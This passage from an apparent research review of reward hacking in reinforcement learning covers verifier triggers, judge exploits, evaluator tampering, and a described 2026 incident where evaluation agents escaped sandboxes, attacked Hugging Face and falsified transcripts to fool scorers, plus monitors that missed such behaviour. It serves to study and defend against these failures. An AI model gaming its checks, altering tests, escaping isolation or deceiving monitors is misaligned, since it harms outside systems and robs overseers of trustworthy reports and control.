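Random checking errors mostly slow learning. Systematic false positives can do more harm, because the policy may learn to produce the feature that causes them (the *trigger*), such as a phrase or a change to a file. A false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Several authors have claimed that models can't exploit programmatic rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, *PRIME* (2025), a paper on process rewards, calls exact answer matching unhackable. They also report that a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026) presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

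The strong claim needs the premise that passing the check is the same as doing the task. Incomplete test suites already break that premise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states the objective formally. RLVR maximizes the probability $p$ that the verifier accepts a response. If the verifier never rejects a correct response,

$$p = c + h,$$

where $c$ is the probability that a response is correct and $h$ the probability that it is wrong but accepted. Raising $h$ by one point improves the objective exactly as much as raising $c$ by one point.

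### How an exploit spreads

Suppose that a share $f$ of responses contain the trigger. The verifier accepts a share $a_t$ of those and a share $a_h$ of the rest, which are honest attempts. After subtracting the average reward, a response with the trigger has an average credit of $(1-f)(a_t - a_h)$. Multiplying by $f$ gives the total push towards the trigger per sampled response:

$$f(1-f)(a_t - a_h).$$

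The push is positive only if the policy sometimes produces the trigger and the trigger earns more reward on average than honest attempts. At first, it grows as the trigger spreads. If the trigger is always rewarded and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the push is 0.008 when 1% of responses contain the trigger and 0.2, or 25 times as much, when half do. Once every response contains the trigger, the push is zero and learning stops.

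A trigger can be very rare at first. If it occurs in one response in a thousand, a batch of 256 responses has a 23% chance of containing it, and a run of 500 batches will contain it about 128 times even if training never makes it more common.

### A planted trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted triggers in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps and also scored every response with the exact checker. Both models solved about 20% of the problems at the start. Gupta and Joshi give these final accuracies:

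| What the verifier accepts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 85.6% |
| Correct answers, and anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Correct answers, and anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The drop from 85.6% to 0.6% is a difference between two runs. Within the "python" run, accuracy fell from about 20%.

Training reinforced a whole way of responding that went with the word, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise normal solution. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote a program, made up its output and gave that as the answer.

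To measure whether such a pattern helps or hurts, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger and $A^*$ is the credit that the exact checker would give. In a group of four with one correct response, the credits are +1.73 and −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong ones, it is −0.58.

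They then trained OLMo repeatedly, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger:

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| More common at the start | Accuracy plateaus | Accuracy collapses |
| Rarer at the start | The trigger spreads and accuracy plateaus | The trigger fades and does no harm |

Each phrase had only one training run. Each candidate appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that a model almost never produces.

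The fading triggers don't fit the simple formula, in which a trigger that always earns reward keeps spreading. The formula assumes the trigger is separate from everything else the policy learns, but in a real network, reinforcing correct arithmetic can also suppress a style that goes with wrong answers. The incentive to use the trigger also shrinks, since its lead in expected reward over honest answers falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as honest success rises from 20% to 90%.

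The same race may explain another result. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, and they attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage uses the exact checker's credits, so it doesn't depend directly on how often the trigger works. If the trigger came with wrong answers, it would have earned a higher average reward than honest attempts when those succeeded 20% of the time, and a lower one once the policy solved more than half of the problems. The policy may have passed that point before the trigger became common.

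The initial error rate is a poor guide to these outcomes. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the correct one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then accepted only the upper or only the lower half of that range. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse accuracy than the full range did, especially for OLMo.

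*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this point more directly by holding the false-positive rate fixed. The checker accepts one designated wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, and the experiment varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. Sharing could either suppress or amplify hacking.

### Exploits in model judges

Many judges can accept short, empty text as a correct answer. In offline tests cited by Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o.

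Policies have learned to exploit the same weakness during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained against a susceptible judge, 94% of the outputs became a stock opening phrase. Li, Wu and Liu trained on MATH with a yes-or-no judge, using ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and stabilized in that state within about 170 steps. The other five didn't collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

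In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy hacked a fine-tuned judge that generates text, and the training reward diverged from the true reward near step 450. The policy did not hack a discriminative judge, which classifies an answer directly.

Agents can also learn to exploit the judges that score them. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on testing agents in changing environments, describes reinforcement-learning experiments in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code where the judge expected ordinary content. The judge then accepted wrong results.

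### Exploits in process reward models

Process reward models are also vulnerable when developers use them to score whole responses. Gupta and Joshi report that Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gain, which means that much of the gain came from wording rather than reasoning. A process reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks in offline tests still failed in training.

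### Tests that the policy can alter

A policy that can change its own tests can pass them without finding a gap in them. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built Countdown-Code, a test bed where models can make such changes. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to hack in Countdown-Code through reinforcement learning alone, and that their true reward plateaued.

Wu and Tang (2026) observed a more complicated pattern in programming problems. The policy's first attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed, and it stopped making them. Later attempts succeeded and became more common, most readily where legitimate solutions earned little reward. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems. Both test beds allowed tampering, so they show what can happen when a model has that access, but not how often production systems allow it.

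### Rules that check a proxy

Models can exploit a deterministic checker even when it works as written. Helff and colleagues (2026) gave models examples and asked them to infer a general logical rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer assigned the right labels to the examples. Models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. During training, the checker's reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale.

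*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies explanations of decisions made by rules written as code, so an exact verifier can check both the decision and the explanation. The experiments trained 4-billion-parameter models against seven weakened verifiers, each with one fault, while the exact verifier scored every response. A verifier that checked only the decision chose the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Its rewards also levelled off within a few steps, which left the policy with little to learn from.

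### Hacking inherited from earlier training

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy already sometimes does, so earlier training affects which hacks it can reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, many developers train a model on another model's written solutions, a form of *distillation*. If some of those solutions contain hacks, the new model can learn them.

Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models, both Qwen, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

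*Wrong the Same Way* describes two competing accounts of reward hacking, that the model inherits it and that reinforcement learning amplifies it. The Countdown-Code results support a combination. Reinforcement learning amplified the hacks that models inherited through distillation, but some models without this distillation also learned to hack. The proportions, two of six models with the distillation and two of eight without it, are too close to show that inheritance makes hacking more likely. Hacking was more severe with the distillation, where true reward collapsed, than without it, where true reward only plateaued.

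### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

A model that learns to exploit its training environments may also misbehave elsewhere. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in production training generalizes into broader misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Richard Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger, 2026) describes a larger experiment. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They meant to approximate a real training run without the usual effort to prevent and detect hacking.

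Hacker-Opus learned to hack those environments. In simulated tests, it then broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward and give dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or achieve a high score.

The model misbehaved only in tests with a clear grader or a chance to earn reward through misconduct. In other tests it appeared aligned, and the team found no evidence of self-preservation or attempts to sabotage research. These results fit a model that pursues the reward for its current task better than they fit one with long-term goals of its own. Ordinary alignment tests could therefore easily miss the problem.

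### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string. Agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because this was an evaluation of trained models, it doesn't show how training shaped their behavior.

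METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags without completing the tasks. They treated these flags as unusable because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the flags. Most of their collective work before the attack went into trying to deceive this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had implemented no such check, and a reconstructed flag would have passed.

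METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. METR's explanation better accounts for the effort the agents spent on transcripts, since they already had the flags. METR had about 1,300 transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool output, all of it small in scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR examined.

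Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wu and Tang likewise found that hacking succeeded most easily when honest work earned little reward.

### Evidence about the cause in training

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own review. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, the agent took control of parts of its environment to complete a task that the provided interface didn't support, and it was rewarded for that too.

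OpenAI also searched past training runs for similar behaviour. Cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents also probed infrastructure outside the task more often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious forms became much more common. OpenAI notes that most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version histories, and that it is often hard to distinguish a cheat from a useful shortcut.

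This is good evidence that training rewarded some exploits before the evaluation, but it doesn't show how much those rewards contributed to the attack. OpenAI also points to the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the influence of messages from other agents. In preliminary tests, the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

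Hacker-Opus provides the closest thing to a causal test. It misbehaved in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, while the checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack. The team tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents. However, Hacker-Opus also received more reinforcement learning than the checkpoint. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

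Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its own Claude models gained access to real systems during misconfigured evaluations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for this biased reasoning, which appeared in reinforcement-learning runs but didn't increase during them. This weakens the case for a single explanation of all the 2026 incidents. But because the search was about biased reasoning, it doesn't rule out reward hacking as a cause of the recklessness Anthropic also found.

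Outside researchers would need far more access to settle the matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requests, which include running the models, searching the training data for similar incidents, and interviewing staff. The most informative step would be to retrain without selected parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes.

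### Defences

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The main results are:

| Defence | Where it was tested in training | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the judge on known triggers | One policy and judge, two datasets | Average false positives fell from 655 to 42 per run, and all eight collapses were prevented | Newly found triggers still fooled the judge in 9–31% of cases |
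| Check the logical rule, not just its labels | One logic task | The gap between the training reward and the true reward stayed near zero | The check is specific to the task |
| Use a process reward model only when every response fails | Mathematics | Avoided the hacking seen with the same kind of model as the main reward | Errors in the main verifier |
| Alternate with an exact verifier | One arithmetic task | Turned plateaus into delays and, with frequent use, prevented collapse | The trigger usually persisted |
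| Remove hacks from distillation data | One test bed | Removed inherited hacking | Hacks learned later |
| Penalize internal signs of a shortcut | One exploit | Phi-4-mini's hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | It still solved only 12.0% of the problems |

*Gaia2* gives a small example with agents, in which a general check on output style stopped an exploit in follow-up runs. The example covers only that one kind of exploit.

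#### Hardened judges and structural checks

Hardening a judge works against the triggers used to train it, and Li and colleagues tested this unusually thoroughly, over ten seeds. The judge is still vulnerable to new triggers, which matters because a policy keeps searching for them during training. Zhao and colleagues used a similar approach to reduce the false-positive rate on known phrases to 0.1%, but they tested it only on fixed responses.

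Structural checks remove the loophole itself. Helff and colleagues' stricter checker is the best example, but someone first had to notice that the original reward measured the wrong thing.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* verifiers before training to find such faults. Fuzzing means feeding a verifier many unusual inputs and inspecting what it accepts. The paper tested verifiers for mathematics, structured tool calls and code. Realistic bugs made the verifiers accept clusters of wrong responses, which search methods and a simple tabular learner could exploit to earn high reward with few correct answers. These experiments show that an optimizer can easily find the faults, but they don't show how quickly a large language model would.

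#### Trusted audits

Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one. When training would otherwise have plateaued, using the exact verifier once every ten steps meant that learning was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step.

In most cases, the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier rewarded every response equally, and the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier. Including those steps protects accuracy, but it leaves the trigger in the finished model and requires an exact verifier, which developers often lack for the tasks where they most need one.

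#### Isolated graders

Isolating the policy from its tests and grader should prevent tampering, but the evidence comes mainly from evaluations. Gupta and Joshi report that Thaman (2026) cut agents' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by hardening the graders, without lowering the task success rate. Rajan repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60. Neither result comes from a training run. Isolation also doesn't fix a judge that accepts an empty answer or a rule that checks the wrong property. It can fail when the environment shares a service with other systems, as in the Hugging Face incident.

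#### Detection

When a model exploits the checker, its reasoning often includes an explicit rationale for doing so. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that this happened in 72% of hacking episodes. A monitor that looks for such rationales would miss the other 28%.

Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic ran new monitors on its incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

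Comparing several responses makes hacks somewhat easier to detect. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model's detection score on artificial coding hacks rose from 0.45 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it reviewed ten attempts together. For hacks that depend on the meaning of the code, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

Detecting reward hacking changes what the policy learns only if the training program acts on the detection. Wu and Tang did this by lowering the credit of responses whose internal activations resembled a shortcut. Suppressing the same signal only during generation, after training, was much less effective and left hacking at 72.3%. OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds for stopping a run. It has not reported results from training with these measures, and a policy may learn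 to exploit the added reward models as well.

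## Training without a trusted answer key

Fixing a wrong label requires someone who knows the right answer. Experts charge a lot to answer hard questions, and some tasks have no single right answer. A finance question may have dozens of acceptable free-text answers, and a request for three bullet points about Paris has no answer key. To train on such tasks, developers have to replace the answer key, the checker or both.

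Methods that train without a trusted answer key lack an independent check on the reward. A mistake that the policy makes confidently gets no reward under a correct key, but it can get full reward when the policy itself supplies the reward. The training reward then rises just as it would in a healthy run. Gupta and Joshi note that errors an outside check would expose become systematic in this setting.

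### Rewarding agreement

The simplest substitute for an answer key is to treat the policy's most common answer as the label. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 80 episodes on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without their answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

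The model was trained on the same problems used to test it, so the result isn't an ordinary test of generalization, although training on one benchmark also raised its scores on others. Gupta and Joshi warn that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data may have included AIME 2024. That can't fully explain the improvement, because a Llama-based reasoning model also improved, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

#### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

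At the start of the Qwen run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were the ones that the true labels would have given. If the label is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, a reward is wrong only when the response matches the false label or gives the true answer. All other responses are wrong and earn 0, as they should. With $m$ for the share of responses that match the false label and $c$ for the share that are correct,

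$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - 0.63\,(m + c),$$

where $m$ and $c$ are averages over the 63% of questions with wrong labels. An accuracy of 92% implies that $m + c$ was about 13%. This is plausible because the model's answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

Most of the 92% reward accuracy, which Zuo and colleagues present as the reason the method works, comes from correctly giving zero reward to wrong responses. For a model with 12.9% accuracy, a checker that rejected every response would be right 87% of the time but provide no training signal. When a question's label is wrong, only wrong responses earn a reward.

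The measure $J$ from the section on random errors gives a better explanation. It is 1 where the label is right and roughly −0.1 where it is wrong, because few wrong responses match the false label. The average is about +0.3, so the useful updates outweigh the harmful ones. Improvements on some questions can then carry over to others and correct their votes. In a run on another competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote.

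#### Why long runs collapse

As more responses match a false label, more wrong answers are rewarded. If every response to a question gives the same wrong answer, all of them are rewarded incorrectly.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses this process for training with a drift penalty of strength β. If the policy optimized fully against one round of votes, the share $p$ of responses with the majority answer would become

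$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update goes only part of the way, but the effect accumulates. If each update raised the odds by 10%, an answer with a 40% share would reach 99% after 50 updates. The paper calls this *sharpening*, since training strengthens what the policy already prefers. In a related experiment that rewarded low entropy, training on 25 separate problems changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only three cases.

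Sharpening alone doesn't explain a collapse, however. If every question settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy would end at the level of the initial vote, which is usually more accurate than a single response. The paper's proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. But in all seven models trained to the point of collapse, reward accuracy eventually fell below 1%, so majority answers that had been right must have become wrong, and updates on some questions must have damaged the answers to others.

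The effect of dataset size supports this. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 problems, at first matched a run with true labels but collapsed by around 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data, even with the most stable settings. In runs of 600 steps, training collapsed with sets of 512 or more problems but not with sets of 32 or 128. The paper suggests that a small set changes the model only locally. Another reason may be that the model's answers to each problem in a small set soon all agree, after which all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

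A small training set can help even without correct labels. Training on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved accuracy on AIME 2024. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than learning the right answers, as the next section discusses.

Other measures of confidence fail in different ways. *Self-certainty* rewards a response when the policy's next-token probabilities are far from uniform. It performed about as well as majority voting and didn't collapse within one pass over the 17,000 problems, but Gupta and Joshi cite longer runs in which it did. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

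An average score can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi report a study of three models trained on majority votes in which accuracy stayed flat or rose, although the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that voting is also poorly suited to questions with several right answers. If the task is to find two primes that add up to 100, a majority vote for 3 and 97 penalizes 47 and 53, which is also correct.

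### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* lists what a good response should do, and a language model judges whether the response does those things. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls its version with a separate judge Soft-RLVR. A model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share of items that the judge marks as satisfied. If a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris and forbids a certain word, a response that uses the word but meets the other two requirements might score 2/3.

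Splitting the judgment into $K$ items reduces noise. If the errors on the items are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to $1/4$ for a single verdict. With seven items, the standard deviation is at most 0.19 instead of 0.5. But averaging doesn't remove a general bias toward yes verdicts, and partial credit rewards responses that fail the task as a whole.

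Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 instruction-following prompts for 500 steps. Its IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 85.0% when a 120-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, and to 88.9% when the reward came directly from rules that check the same kinds of instruction. Training with a checklist beat training with a single overall verdict by 3.4 points when the judge was a weaker, 20-billion-parameter model, but trailed by 0.6 points with the stronger judge, presumably because its single verdicts were less noisy.

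Because these prompts came with known constraints, the team could separate errors in the checklist from errors by the judge. After 200 steps, the IFEval scores were:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The known constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The rules themselves gave 87.2, which was 3.2 points higher than the result with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the larger judge. A better judge can't supply a requirement that the checklist omits. A perfect checklist recovered 2.6 of those points, and a perfect judge recovered the other 0.6.

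This is a favourable test, since rules could already check every constraint, and medicine is harder. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had references. In another medical study, a weak judge wrongly credited the policy with more and more criteria, and these errors grew from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria. A strong judge prevented that growth, but the policy still learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, and judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

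#### When the policy is its own judge

Using the policy as the judge removes the need for a second model, but the policy can then also raise its reward by judging more leniently. When Dash and colleagues tried this on the same prompts without safeguards, the model drifted towards answering yes to everything. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

Soft-SVeRL adds two main safeguards. First, it also trains the model as a judge, using examples with known verdicts and the model's own recent responses on which repeated judgments largely agree. Second, it penalizes yes votes on responses that failed the checklist overall. With eight votes per item, the IFEval score rose 3.1 points to 77.0% after 100 steps. That gain is far smaller than the one a separate judge achieved, and 100 steps are too few to show that the safeguards prevent a collapse like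 the one at step 400. The method reduces the need for trusted labels but still depends on outside verdicts.

Self-judging is safer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged its own expressions. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 but recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Even on this task, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

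### Scoring the probability of the reference

Probability-based methods such as VeriFree keep the reference answer but drop the verifier. After the policy writes its reasoning, the reward is the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Sampling an answer and requiring an exact match would give the same average reward, but with more noise.

Like exact matching, it handles paraphrases poorly. Reasoning that usually ends in "Quantum physics is not deterministic" earns little if the reference is "No". Long references are also a problem, because one unexpected word can sharply lower the product of the token probabilities. RLPR therefore averages the probabilities. For a five-token reference with probabilities of 0.9 for four tokens and 0.1 for the fifth, the product is 0.07 and the average is 0.74. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct response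 above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one.

*Conditional Expectation Reward* (CER), which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, gives credit to paraphrases. It asks whether the reasoning that leads to the policy's answer $a$ also tends to lead to the reference $a^*$. With $s_1, \dots, s_M$ for the reasoning in $M$ responses to the question,

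$$\rho(a, a^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)}.$$

This is the average probability of the reference, weighted by how strongly each piece of reasoning supports $a$. Suppose that three responses give these probabilities:

| Answer | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Reasoning 3 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
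| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The paraphrase receives almost as much reward as the reference, whereas exact matching would give it none. But this method can also reward wrong answers. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, the wrong answer 13 had a CER of 0.31. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to 13 being close to 14, but it is probably because similar reasoning produces both numbers.

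They also prove that the expected CER equals the expected exact-match reward. The two still train the policy in different directions, because CER depends on the policy's weights and the training program ignores that dependence, treating each reward as a fixed number. If the program followed the full gradient, CER would on average favour only exact matches, and training would no longer favour paraphrases.

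The team trained two Qwen3 base models for one pass over 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, in batches of 32. They also trained on 7,500 mathematics problems for five passes. The average scores on six benchmarks were:

| Reward | 4B, general | 8B, general | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
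| Model verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

CER had the highest scores on general data and was about level with rules in mathematics. VeriFree did worse than exact matching on general data, even though the two have the same expected reward when only one answer counts as correct. CER's lead over rules is only 0.6 to 1.1 points, so it needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. The general benchmarks were multiple-choice, so they didn't test free-form answers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, CER took 67.4 hours with 16 samples per reward, compared with 54.7 for rules. With four samples, it took 55.6 hours and still scored 48.0.

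### Adding a little outside verification

Filtering or reweighting votes by the policy's own confidence can delay a collapse, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the policy's samples confidently agree on. A small amount of outside information can correct such answers if it covers the right questions.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) run one Lean check per group of responses, on the majority answer. If Lean verifies that answer, the responses that gave it receive a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true labels. As discussed earlier, the translation into Lean is imperfect, so a verified answer can still be wrong.

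The Lean check is often inconclusive, and rewarding the majority answer in those cases would bring back the original problem. JURY-RL instead penalizes the majority and divides reward among the other answers by popularity. Suppose four of eight responses give answer A, three give B and one gives C. With the penalty strength set to 1, A receives −0.25, B receives +0.33 and C receives 0. This stops an unproven majority from growing, but it reinforces a runner-up that is also unproven, and it penalizes a correct majority whenever the translation or the proof search fails.

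Where no proof checker applies, an alternative is to buy true labels for some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, select a few problems for true labels and use the policy's own labels for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. A true label changes nothing where the majority label is already right, so it helps to choose problems where the majority is wrong. If 30% of majority labels are wrong, replacing a random 20% of all labels leaves 24% wrong on average, while replacing only wrong ones leaves 10%.

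Even an unreliable verifier can help if its verdicts are used only to weight votes. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based verifier with a precision of 25% to 39%. Training with votes weighted by its verdicts beat training with plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the verdicts to exclude responses from the vote made results worse.

A check with 30% precision is useful if only 10% of responses are correct, because passing it triples the chance that a response is right. Suppose a wrong answer has seven votes, one of which passes, and the correct answer has five, three of which pass. If a passing vote counts three times, the correct answer wins by 11 to 9. A strict filter would also choose correctly here, but it would discard every correct vote on a question where the tool passes only wrong responses. Weighting keeps those votes, so a large correct majority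 can still outweigh the wrong responses that pass.

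## Judging whether reasoning has improved

A model's score can rise even when its training rewards are wrong. In one experiment from the previous section, training on 32 problems with almost entirely wrong labels still improved accuracy on AIME 2024. A score may rise because the model has gained a new ability, because it uses an existing ability more reliably, or because of an artefact of the test, such as a poor prompt or problems the model saw in pretraining. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run.

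### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward. One version ignored the response and flipped a fair coin. Another used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and improved by these amounts:

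| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On MATH-500, rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Only the remaining 7.7 points clearly depended on the rewards being correct.

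The effect was much weaker on other models and on newer questions. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than every model in the study, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. When Shao and colleagues reran TTRL, the majority-vote method, on several model families, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

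Rewarding responses by coin flip doesn't favor correct ones, even when most responses are correct. If 60% of all responses are correct, so are about 60% of the rewarded ones and about 60% of the penalized ones. After GRPO subtracts the group average, correct and wrong responses both have an expected credit of zero. The correctness of most rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain why the score rose. A full explanation needs to include what moved the policy in a consistent direction and why that direction raised the score.

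### Clipping as a source of direction

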